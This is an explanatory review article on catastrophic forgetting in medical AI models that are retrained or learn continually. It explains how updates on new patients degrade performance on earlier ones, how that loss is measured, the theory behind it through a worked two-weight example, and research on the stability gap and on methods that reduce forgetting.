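# Catastrophic forgetting in clinical AI models that keep learning, and the risk to patients

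## What is catastrophic forgetting, and why does it matter for medical AI?

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on new data makes it perform much worse on earlier data. When a manufacturer or hospital retrains a medical model on new patients, the risk is that the model becomes more accurate for them but less accurate for the patients it used to handle well.

In a simple example from *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Maryland. They then continued the training on 5,000 X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model's AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.645 to 0.883 on the Boston patients and fell from 0.835 to 0.691 on the Maryland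 ones. The experiment used archived images and did not affect anyone's care. If radiologists in Maryland had been using the model, the update would have made it much worse at detecting pneumothorax in their patients, and a test on Boston patients alone would have shown only the improvement.

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the loss as rapid and drastic. They stress that the network has enough room for both sets of data, because it can learn both if training mixes them together. The loss comes from training on one set after the other. There is no agreed threshold for calling forgetting catastrophic, so the term covers moderate losses like the one in Maryland as well as total collapse.

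Forgetting is also harmless in some settings. Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Continual learning in medical image analysis*, give the example of transfer learning, in which developers take a network trained on millions of everyday photographs and train it further on a small set of scans. The network may get worse at photographs, but the developers no longer need it for those. Similarly, a hospital that has scrapped an old scanner loses nothing if the model gets worse at reading that scanner's images. Forgetting is dangerous when an updated model replaces one that earlier kinds of patients still depend on.

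### Forgetting and data shift

The X-ray experiment showed a second failure, data shift, which is easy to confuse with forgetting. Data shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. Before any retraining, the Maryland model scored 0.835 on Maryland patients but only 0.645 on Boston patients. The network was the same in both tests, but the patients, the machines and the habits of the reporting doctors differed.

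To distinguish forgetting from data shift, evaluators can compare the model's performance on the same test patients before and after its update. They can detect data shift by testing an unchanged model on different patients.

Kumari and colleagues divide data shift into three forms. The inputs can change while their meaning stays the same, as when a laboratory stains its tissue slides with a different dye. The mix of labels can change, for instance because new annotators lean towards one diagnosis. The link between image and diagnosis can also change, as it did when doctors learned more about what COVID-19 looks like on a chest X-ray. Data shift has affected products in use. Wu and colleagues cite a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, that performed much worse in a new hospital than first reported. The model was not retrained in that case, so forgetting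 was not involved.

If a hospital model's results get worse in the month after an update, the update may have damaged the model, the hospital may have begun to see different patients, or both. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, propose a way to separate these effects. They measure learning (how much an update improves the model on current data), potential (how much performance changes because the dataset has changed) and retention (how well the updated model performs on the test data of earlier versions). Forgetting shows up as poor retention.

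### Why clinical models change

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from labelled cases, such as X-rays that a radiologist has already read. The computer runs a batch of cases through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the labels, an error called the loss. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Developers can later update the network by starting from the trained weights and running the same cycle on new cases. Using only new cases, with no protection against forgetting, is called sequential fine-tuning, and the loss then no longer measures errors on the old patients' cases.

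Developers have good reasons to update their models. Qazi, Hashmi and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning in Medical Imaging from Theory to Practice*, list several: a new medical centre joins with its own equipment and population, scanners wear out or are replaced, a new type of image becomes available, or doctors want the model to answer a further question. New diseases also appear. A model that isn't updated tends to become less reliable as the data change. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) adds that cases from the hospitals already using a product are especially valuable for improving it there. These cases are often the easiest to get, because they can stay on the hospital's own computers.

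The obvious remedy is joint training, in which developers train the model on all old and new data together, but often they cannot do this. Lee and Lee (2020), in *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice*, cite privacy law, the limits of patient consent and the cost of computing, and they expect methods that use only new data to be more realistic in healthcare. These obstacles have led to interest in continual learning, which means training a model on data that arrive in sequence, with limited or no access to earlier data.

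The term "continual learning" can mislead because it describes a way of training, and readers can infer little from it about how a product behaves in a clinic. A locked model does not change with use and gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot forget. An adaptive model changes in distinct, numbered versions. Its maker may well use continual learning to produce version 2 from version 1, but somebody can test version 2 on data from the earlier patients before release and reject it.

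A continuously learning model has no such moment, since its weights change while it is in use. Lee and Lee describe how one might predict which patients will die within three months, then update its weights directly from the recorded outcomes once that time has passed. The doctors in this example do not act on the predictions, so a bad version does little harm. Lee and Lee worry more about a model that sets drug doses or adjusts a ventilator, because each new version would affect patients immediately, with no separate data to check it on first.

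Almost all the evidence about forgetting comes from experiments, partly because manufacturers rarely report retraining. Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's approval documents up to July 2023 and found 416 distinct AI devices. Manufacturers reported retraining on new data for only six. For several of those six, they described a larger training set, which suggests that they trained on old and new cases together. The count would miss any unreported retraining.

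### Three kinds of sequence

How hard forgetting is to avoid depends on what changes between training stages. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes new domains, new classes and new tasks.

With new domains, the question and the possible answers stay the same, but the inputs change. For example, a model that separates tumour from healthy tissue on one centre's scans must then do the same on scans from a second centre, where a different scanner gives different contrast. The Maryland and Boston X-rays are another example. Kumari and colleagues found this to be the most common set-up in medical imaging research, used in 44.4% of the studies they reviewed.

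With new classes, the model has more possible answers to choose from. In an example from Qazi and colleagues, a model first learns to tell brain tumours from background, and then must also identify lung tumours. This is usually the hardest kind, because the network has to separate conditions that never appeared together in its training. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias report that this is very difficult for networks, especially when they cannot store old examples. About 32% of the imaging studies took this form.

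When a model learns new tasks, it is always told which task to perform. Qazi and colleagues use the same two tumours as an example. The model learns to outline brain tumours and later lung tumours, and each scan comes with a label stating which to outline. The images could be identical to those in the previous example, and only the label differs. The label lets a developer build a separate network for each task, which prevents forgetting entirely. With new domains, this approach works only if the system can first identify which domain a scan comes from. That may be feasible for different scanners, since image files usually record the machine's make and model, but there is no similar record of a gradual change in the patient population.

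Kumari and colleagues add a case they rate the least challenging, in which more data of the same kind keep arriving, for instance because pathologists label a collection in batches. They also warn that authors use the word "task" loosely, often for any stage in a sequence. The word has that loose meaning in the standard formula for forgetting.

### How to measure the loss

Four measures of performance recur in the medical experiments. One is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random well one. The retrained X-ray model, with an AUROC of 0.691, would rank the patient with a pneumothorax higher in about 69 of 100 such pairs.

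Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and a model raises 90 alarms, 40 of them correct. Its sensitivity is 40/50, or 0.80, and its PPV is 40/90, or 0.44. If the same model is used in a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, it still flags 80% of them and still raises a false alarm for about 5% of the other patients. That makes 8 correct alarms and roughly 52 false ones, so the PPV drops to 0.13 although the model has not changed. A falling PPV is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless the proportion of ill patients has stayed constant.

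AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. If an update lowers every patient's score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but fewer ill patients reach the alarm threshold, so sensitivity falls. A study that reports only AUROC can miss this.

The Dice score is used for segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour. It is twice the area that the model's outline shares with an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the model marks 120 pixels, the expert marks 80, and 70 pixels are in both outlines, the score is 140/200, or 0.70. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement.

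Any of these can feed into a measure of forgetting. The usual one is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined using accuracy. Train a model on T tasks in order, and write R(t,i) for its performance on task i after training on task t. Backward transfer is the mean, over the earlier tasks i = 1 to T − 1, of

R(T,i) − R(i,i)

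that is, final performance on a task minus performance just after the model learned it. Say a model learns from hospital A, then B, then C. Hospital A scored 0.90 when its own training ended and scores 0.80 at the finish, while hospital B goes from 0.88 to 0.84. The changes are −0.10 and −0.04, so backward transfer is −0.07. Negative values mean forgetting. A positive value would mean that later training had helped with earlier patients.

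The average can hide a large loss at one hospital. A gain of 0.05 at one hospital and a loss of 0.19 at another also average −0.07, but patients at the second hospital would be far worse off than in the first example. A model that learns almost nothing can score close to zero because it has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato saw this effect when they trained an unprotected network on 20 versions of a set of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass through each version and −0.40 with five, because the extra passes taught the network each version better and left it with more to forget. Its final average accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.89 for the same design trained on all the versions shuffled together. Backward transfer should therefore be read alongside accuracy, preferably for each hospital separately.

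### The first experiments

The researchers who popularised neural networks in the 1980s knew that new training would disturb old learning, but they expected the effect to be mild. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the effects of many small weight changes on earlier tasks might mostly cancel out.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on simple arithmetic, in an experiment described in French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network learned 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then began learning 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers to the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later they had fallen to 1%, and by the fifteenth round to zero. French also describes a much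 older study in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first set only gradually. This contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the network's forgetting catastrophic.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks trained on items one after another. He tried several modified designs, including one with knowledge built in beforehand, but none solved the problem. French reports that other researchers soon found the loss was sometimes less complete than it looked, because a network that failed on every old item could often relearn them very quickly. Later work showed that relearning was not always this quick.

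French treats these results as an extreme form of the trade-off between stability and plasticity that any memory faces. A system must be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep what it has, and improving one tends to weaken the other. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi trace the idea to work by Stephen Grossberg in 1982. The trade-off applies to medical devices too. When Burgon and colleagues simulated changes in a patient population, models coped with gradual change and kept their earlier performance, but when change was rapid, learning about the new patients came at the expense of retaining what the models had learned about the old ones.

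## Why does learning from new patients overwrite what a network knew?

A neural network uses the same weights to make predictions for patients from every hospital. When training changes a weight to correct an error on a new patient, it also changes any predictions for earlier patients that depend on that weight.

Gradient descent, the training procedure, adjusts the network only to reduce the loss. In sequential fine-tuning, the loss measures errors only on new patients, so it does not register when an update makes the model worse for earlier patients, and later updates do not correct the problem. The model keeps its earlier performance only where training on the new data happens not to interfere with it.

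### An example with two weights

A model with only two weights can show the problem. It takes two findings from a scan, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, multiplies each by its weight, and adds the results to get a score. A score of 1 means ill and 0 means well. The loss is the squared difference between the score and the correct label.

Hospital A's patients have both findings and are ill, so their input is (1, 1) and their target is 1. Training starts with both weights at zero. The two findings always occur together, so every step raises both weights equally. Training ends with the weights at (0.5, 0.5), which give Hospital A's patients the correct score of 1.

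Hospital B's patients have finding 1 only and are well, so their input is (1, 0) and their target is 0. The model first scores them 0.5. Training on Hospital B alone lowers the first weight to 0. The second weight doesn't affect these patients' scores, so it stays at 0.5, and the final weights are (0, 0.5). Hospital B's patients now score 0, which is correct, but the score for Hospital A's patients has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

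The weights (0, 1) would have been right for both hospitals. To reach them, training would have had to lower the first weight and raise the second, and only Hospital A's cases could have raised the second. The main protective methods change the loss. Rehearsal puts some old cases back into it, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier cases.

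The damage also depends on which findings the two groups of patients share. If Hospital B's patients had shown only a third finding, which had its own weight, training on them would have changed only that weight, and Hospital A's patients would still score 1.

### How much damage a weight change does

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derive an approximation for the rise in the old loss. Let w be the weights at the end of the old training, and d the change that the new training makes to them. A standard second-order expansion gives

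old loss at (w + d) ≈ old loss at w + d′g + ½ d′Hd

where g is the slope of the old loss at w, d′ is d written as a row, and H is the curvature, a table showing how sharply the old loss bends as each pair of weights moves. If the old training ended near a minimum, the slope is about zero and the middle term drops out. The rise in the old loss is then roughly ½ d′Hd.

In the two-weight example, every entry of H is 2 and d is (−0.5, 0), so the formula gives a rise in loss of 0.25. This equals the squared error when the network scores Hospital A's patients 0.5 instead of 1. The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

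Because the slope term is missing, very small weight changes do almost no harm, but the harm grows with the square of the change, so doubling d quadruples it. The direction of the change matters as much as its size. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) is a larger change than moving to (0, 0.5), but it doesn't increase Hospital A's loss, which is flat along the line where one weight falls as the other rises. Sequential fine-tuning has no information about which directions are flat for the old patients.

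Mirzadeh and colleagues also show that the rise is at most half the largest curvature in any direction, multiplied by the squared length of d. In a network with millions of weights, the true rise is usually well below this limit because the change rarely lines up with the direction of largest curvature. They admit that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for large changes, but defend it by arguing that the loss of a large network tends to be well behaved near a minimum.

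According to the formula, a model at a flat minimum should forget less. To test this, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on one set of handwritten digits and then another, with and without settings that favour flat minima, such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Networks trained without these settings forgot twelve times as much as networks trained with them in both rounds. Using the settings only in the first round removed about three quarters of the forgetting, and using them only in the second removed about a third. How much a medical model forgets may therefore depend partly on how its maker trained the first version.

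Forgetting depends on the new data as well as the curvature of the old loss, because the new data affect d. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that forgetting varied greatly with the choice of second task even when the first task, and so the curvature, stayed the same. The largest entry in the first gradient on the new data correlated strongly with how much the network later forgot.

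Forgetting can also compound over repeated updates. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) extends the formula to a series of updates and finds an extra term for the interaction between each weight change and those before it. Suppose we add a Hospital C to the example, whose patients are well and have only finding 2. Training on them lowers the second weight to 0 too. Either hospital's update alone would raise Hospital A's squared error by 0.25, but together they raise it by 1. No pair of weights fits all three hospitals perfectly, but training on all three together would have found a much better compromise.

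Some evidence from medical images supports this account. In *EWC-Guided Diffusion Replay for Exemplar Free Continual Learning in Medical Imaging*, Harit, Prew and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of archived images, including chest X-rays. Instead of the curvature, they used the Fisher information, which is easier to compute and measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. The networks tended to forget more when the sensitive weights had moved further.

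### Similar patients, different answers

Training on Hospital B's patients caused damage because they shared a finding with Hospital A's patients but needed a different answer. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) analyzes this effect in a simplified network in which only the output layer changes. The change in an old case's score is limited by how much its features overlap with those of the new cases, multiplied by the size of the errors on the new cases. Nothing is forgotten when there is no overlap, and little is forgotten when the new cases are the same as the old ones, because the errors are small. The risk is greatest between these extremes, when the new cases share features with the old ones but still produce large errors.

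Ramasesh and colleagues tested the prediction by blending photographs from an old and a new task in different proportions and using the blends as the second task. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. A review, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites a 2021 study that reached the same result using a different method, and a 2013 study in which the effect of similarity was inconsistent across network designs.

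Developers cannot judge how similar two tasks are just by looking at the data, because forgetting depends on how the network represents them. When Ramasesh and colleagues first trained a network on two kinds of object, it forgot less if the second task was also about objects than if it was about animals. When the first task mixed animals and objects, the result reversed, and forgetting was worst for the categories most like the new ones. The researchers attribute this to the mixed task forcing the network to represent animals and objects differently, so that later training on one interfered less with the other.

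In another experiment, the categories stayed the same but the species within two of them changed. "Small mammals", for example, went from hamsters and mice to shrews and squirrels. Among the categories whose pictures had not changed, performance fell most on large carnivores. Similarly, updating a medical model on one disease could damage its detection of another that looks like it. *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning* (Babendererde, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case in which a model for chest CT scans adapts to COVID-19 and loses its ability to find lesions caused by bacterial pneumonia.

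### Which layers change

A network processes an image in layers. The layers near the input pick out simple patterns such as edges, later layers combine these into more specific features, and the output layer turns the last set of features into an answer.

Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting occurs mostly in the layers near a network's output. They trained networks on five categories of small photographs and then on five others, then restored some layers to their old weights. Restoring the layers nearest the output recovered much of the lost accuracy on the first five categories, while restoring those nearest the input helped far less. Keeping the layers nearest the input fixed during the second training hardly affected learning. The pattern held in three common network designs.

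Medical segmentation networks have a different shape. In *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026) studied one, a 3D version of the widely used nnU-Net. Its encoder blocks compress a scan step by step into a small internal summary, called the bottleneck, and its decoder blocks expand the summary back into a full-size outline. The researchers first trained the network on 214 MRI scans to outline the wall and cavity of the uterus, fibroids and cysts. They then trained it on 108 PET/CT scans to outline endometrial tumours, in several runs, each allowing a larger part of the network to change, from the bottleneck outwards. Each task had its own output layer, and the one for the MRI task stayed fixed.

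| Part of the network retrained | Weights retrained | Dice lost on MRI task | Dice reached on PET/CT task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck only | 5.5 million | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Bottleneck and 1 pair of blocks | 19.8 million | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Bottleneck and 2 pairs | 33.9 million | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Bottleneck and 3 pairs | 42.5 million | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Whole network | 44.4 million | 0.64 | 0.87 |

A loss of 0.64 was nearly the model's entire score on the MRI task. Most of the damage appeared as retraining expanded from one pair of blocks to three, while performance on the tumours kept improving gradually. The average change per weight was a poor guide to forgetting because it stayed between 0.0043 and 0.0056 in every row. Retraining more blocks also moves more weights, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of where the weights moved from the effect of how much they moved. The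 total distance the weights moved was about three times as large with two pairs of blocks as with the bottleneck alone.

A further experiment comes closer to separating them. With the bottleneck and two pairs of blocks open to change, Saqib and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to a quarter of its usual value, and the loss on the MRI task fell from 0.27 to 0.10. They then gave each block its own learning rate, which shifted most of the movement into the bottleneck, and the loss fell to 0.03. The average change per weight was slightly larger than with the quarter rate, so smaller steps cannot explain this further improvement. Separate rates lowered Dice on the new task by about 0.02. Over three training runs, the average loss was 0.05 with separate rates and 0.36 with the usual rate. When the whole network was open to change, separate rates made no difference,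 and the loss stayed at 0.64.

The results fit the curvature formula, in which equally large changes can do very different amounts of harm. They don't show whether the input side or the output side was responsible, because Saqib and colleagues always released encoder and decoder blocks in matching pairs. The study also covers only one network design and always starts with the same MRI task. A smaller experiment that moved from those MRI scans to MRI scans of patients with endometriosis gave a similar pattern, with a loss of 0.06 for the bottleneck alone and 0.64 for two pairs of blocks. Severe forgetting can therefore happen without a new type of scanner. Saqib and colleagues call this experiment exploratory because they had looked at test results when choosing which scans to use.

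### Is the knowledge erased or out of reach?

The output layer for the MRI task never changed in these experiments, but its outlines became almost useless because the features reaching it had changed. The network may have lost the information about the uterus, or it may have kept that information in a form the old output layer could not use.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second possibility with a thought experiment. If somebody shuffled the features before they reached the output layer, accuracy would collapse even though no information had been lost. Researchers usually test whether the information remains with a linear probe. They freeze the network after it has forgotten a task, train a new output layer on the old task's data, and measure how much accuracy returns. In one of the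 paper's experiments, accuracy on a first set of photographs fell from about 85% to 64% after training on a second set, but a probe still reached 80%.

A network can sometimes recover much of the accuracy it has lost on an old task. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained a network on ten groups of photographs in turn. Accuracy on the first group fell from 54.8% to zero, but a new output layer brought it back to 41.5%. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found that accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of new training. Retraining on half of the old data at that point restored accuracy to nearly 100%, and doing so at the end of the new training restored it to 96%.

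In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a language model facts about invented people and then trained it only on facts about new people. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered without any old data as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Training first shifted the internal representations of all the facts in the same direction, which disrupted recall but left the old facts distinct from one another. Once the model had learned the new facts, further training reversed this shift, while smaller changes to the representations of individual facts built up and did lasting damage. The collapse occurred only when the new answers all came from one part of the model's range of possible answers. An update in which nearly all the new patients have the same few diagnoses might be comparable, but nobody has shown this effect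 in a medical model.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, raise a strong objection to treating probe results as evidence that what a network learned has survived. A probe can do fairly well on a task the network has never seen, because features learned elsewhere are useful for it. They therefore compare what a network loses with what it had gained from the task. Suppose a probe scores 60% before the network trains on a task, 75% just after, and 61% some tasks later. The network has lost 14 of the 15 points it gained from training on the task.

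The features lost almost everything they had gained when measured this way on a sequence of photograph tasks, as the outputs did. The other tasks could have taught the network what it seemed to retain from the first few. Hess and colleagues checked this by training a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, and by the end it scored about as well on that task as the network that had trained on it. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the basic measurement on another collection of photographs and also reported that probe accuracy dropped quickly to its level before the task was learned.

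This objection weakens Trivedi and Melwani's conclusion that forgetting is mainly a failure to access old knowledge. After nine further tasks, probes on their network's two earliest blocks scored about 67% on the first task, compared with 54.8% for the original network. Preserving old knowledge would not have raised the score, so later training must have contributed some of the features the probes used. They did not compare their network with one that skipped the first task.

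In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) support a position between the two. They used a simple linear mapping to translate a network's altered features back into their old form. This restored most of the lost performance, but recovery was incomplete for most training methods, and with sequential fine-tuning it declined as the network learned more tasks. None of the fine-grained features they tracked had vanished completely. Together, the experiments suggest that much of a sudden drop in performance comes from losing access to knowledge the network still holds, but that knowledge specific to the old data also erodes, and this erosion matters more the longer training continues.

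### What makes recovery possible

After training on Hospital B, the two-weight model has weights of (0, 0.5). The second weight still carries what the model learned from Hospital A, but on the wrong scale, and doubling every score would give the ideal weights of (0, 1). Somebody would need data from at least one Hospital A patient to know that doubling is the right correction.

That remaining information can fade under weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the example, it would pull the second weight towards zero, because no patient at Hospital B pushes it back up. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) proves a similar result for larger networks late in training, where what remains of the old data's signal shrinks by a constant factor at every step. If the factor were 0.9999, about 37% would remain after 10,000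 steps. Weight decay also limits other changes that would obscure the signal, so its overall effect is mixed.

Lanzillotta and colleagues found considerable loss in the features themselves when the inputs changed but the possible answers stayed the same, as usually happens when a model moves to a new hospital. The loss was negligible in networks pretrained on large, general image collections. However, the researchers measured the absolute drop, so Hess and colleagues' objection applies here too: a pretrained network starts with good features and has less to gain from each task. A pretrained network's output layer could still fail on old cases.

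Making a network larger has a similarly limited effect. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the number of weights about tenfold and saw little change in the proportion of accuracy lost. In an experiment by Davari and colleagues, quadrupling a network's width raised its final accuracy on the first task only from 20.8% to 21.2%. Probe accuracy rose more, from 64.8% to 70.5%, so the wider network had kept or acquired better features.

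Useful features that survive inside a model do not protect patients when its predictions are wrong, but they do affect how much work and data a repair requires. If the features remain, a small set of old labelled cases may be enough to fit a new output layer. Davari and colleagues tried this with five old images per category, after training the network with a loss function that better preserves its features. Accuracy on the first of ten tasks was 48%, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning, but still far below the roughly 80% the networks had reached when they first learned it. If the features have degraded, the developer must retrain more of the network and will need more old data. Both repairs require the old patients' records, which the developer may no longer have. Restoring a saved copy of the earlier model recovers its old performance exactly, but loses everything learned since.

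## How suddenly does performance fall?

During training, a network can lose most of its accuracy on old cases within a few weight updates, and may then regain some of it. The speed of this fall affects patients only if somebody uses the weights before training has finished. Otherwise, performance in the clinic changes all at once, when a finished new version replaces the old one.

### Falls within ten updates

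Researchers usually test a network only after it has finished learning each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested it after every weight update, on 1,000 images from each task. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a network on handwritten-digit tasks one after another, with two new digits in each task. The steepest fall in accuracy within ten updates averaged 86 percentage points, although training on each pair of digits lasted about 500 updates.

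In their main experiments, De Lange and colleagues used rehearsal, storing between 1,000 and 10,000 old images and mixing them in equal numbers with the new ones. They chose the training settings that gave the best final accuracy. Performance on old tasks still fell sharply at the start of each new task, then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap. In the table, the lowest accuracy is each old task's worst accuracy after the network had learned it, averaged over the tasks.

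| Sequence, with rehearsal | Steepest fall within 10 updates | Lowest accuracy, tested every update | Lowest accuracy, tested every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 tasks | 18 points | 73% | 91% |
| Small photographs, 5 tasks | 71 points | 0% | 2% |
| Larger photographs, 20 tasks | 57 points | 0.5% | 3% |
| The same objects in 4 visual styles | 15 points | 10% | 16% |

The digit experiments give the clearest example of a temporary fall in accuracy, and testing every 100 updates misses most of it. In the photograph experiments, the networks also showed heavy, lasting forgetting, so their accuracy was low even between the dips. In two of five runs on the small photographs, testing every 100 updates also missed a fall to zero accuracy on one of the tasks.

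The gap was larger when consecutive tasks differed more. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three copies of the digits, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between copies from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. A developer who checked only the final accuracy would have thought the larger rotation did little harm.

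### Why rehearsal acts too late

With rehearsal, each update combines two gradients, one that reduces errors on new cases and one that reduces errors on old cases. De Lange and colleagues point out that the old-case gradient is close to zero when training on new data starts, because the network already fits the old cases. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new cases. Once those updates cause errors on the old cases, the old-case gradient grows and the network relearns them. Measurements on the digits confirmed that this gradient was very small just after each switch.

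The two-weight model from the previous section shows the same delay. Hospital A's patients have both findings and are ill. After training on them, the model has weights of (0.5, 0.5) and correctly gives them a score of 1. Hospital B's patients have only the first finding and are well. Suppose training now uses patients from both hospitals equally, and each update moves each weight by a tenth of its gradient.

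The model has no error on Hospital A's patients at the first update, so they contribute nothing to it. Hospital B's patients lower the first weight to 0.4, and Hospital A's score drops to 0.9. The model's errors on Hospital A's patients then push both weights up, but too weakly to stop the fall, and Hospital A's score falls to about 0.85 after three updates. It then recovers, passing 0.99 by the fortieth update, and training ends with the weights at (0, 1), which is right for both hospitals. Smaller updates would hardly help, because the score still dips to about 0.86 however small they are.

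EWC has a similar delay because its penalty depends on how far the weights have moved from their old values. The penalty is zero at the first update and tiny for the next few. De Lange and colleagues found a stability gap with EWC and with two other methods that add a penalty to the loss. Their explanation fits less well with Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory, which alters any update that would increase the loss on stored old cases. In theory this should prevent the fall, but the gap was larger than with ordinary rehearsal.

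### Keeping all the old data does not prevent the fall

The gap remains even when the network can rehearse every old case instead of a small sample. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) tested this in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* by keeping all the old training data and adding each new task to it. On rotated digits, the network finished with an average accuracy of 97.5%, but its lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 86.7%. On photographs sorted into 20 broad categories, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%.

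The loss in this experiment covered all the old and new data, so a poor approximation of the old loss cannot explain the fall. Hess and colleagues conclude that researchers need to improve the path that training takes through the possible weights, as well as the loss it minimises. They cite earlier work that found straight paths between a network's old weights and its final joint weights, along which the old loss stayed low. The two-weight model has such a path, the straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). The weights add up to 1 everywhere on this line, so Hospital A's patients would keep scoring 1, but gradient descent leaves the line at its first step.

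Finding a better path is harder than showing that one exists. In preregistered experiments, Hess and colleagues combined rehearsal with the update rule from Gradient Episodic Memory. This raised the lowest accuracy on rotated digits from 83.1% to 84.1%. On the 20 categories of photographs, it reduced the lowest accuracy from 33.2% to 7.2% and halved the final accuracy. A version of the rule that needs less computation made almost no difference.

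Performance can drop suddenly even when the new data are similar to the old. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites an experiment in which the gap appeared even though every task came from the same distribution and the network kept training on all of them. *Chunking* (2023) reports sudden drops in test performance when a network starts on a new portion of one dataset, with or without rehearsal. A hospital could therefore see a dip while its model trains on next month's scans, even if they come from the same scanner and the same kinds of patient.

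However, Hess and colleagues saw no clear gap on the 20 categories when they showed the network each photograph only once, in small batches and with a lower learning rate.

### Attempts to shrink the gap

One suspected cause is momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update into the next. It usually speeds up training, but after a switch to new data it can push the weights too far in the direction they first move. With a typical amount of momentum, Hospital A's score in the two-weight example falls to about 0.70 instead of 0.85.

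*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) compared training methods while keeping all the old data available. On handwritten digits, networks trained with momentum lost on average 27% of their old-task accuracy after switching to a new task, and those trained with Adam, another popular method, lost 28%. Networks trained without momentum lost only 3%. All the networks finished at about 99% accuracy, so testing only at the end would not have revealed these differences. On larger photographs, removing momentum reduced the loss less, from 41% to 33%, and lowered final accuracy from 46.8% to 43.0%.

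The paper's own method multiplies the weights by a factor, called the gain, that rises when the network's predictions become uncertain and then decays. A higher gain makes the network learn faster and makes its loss less sharply curved in the weights it uses for predictions. The average fall was 2% on the digits and 13% on small photographs, where momentum gave 43%. On the 20 broad categories, the fall was 22%, against 23% with momentum, a difference well within the variation between runs. The method seems to help least when the categories stay the same and the images change, which is the usual situation when a medical model moves to a new hospital. The rotated digits are a partial exception. The method halved the fall seen with momentum there, but training without momentum did equally well.

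Loss smoothing deals more directly with the sudden change in the training goal. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, start with the old loss and shift gradually to the new one, using

(1 − α) × old loss + α × new loss

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of updates. In the two-weight model, a gradual change of this kind would give the second weight time to rise as the first one falls. For their test of the stability gap, Patil and colleagues combined the idea with rehearsal, increasing the influence of each new image gradually and never removing the old images completely. The temporary fall on small photographs became much smaller. The method needs old data or stored targets, and smoothing for too long made networks worse at the new task.

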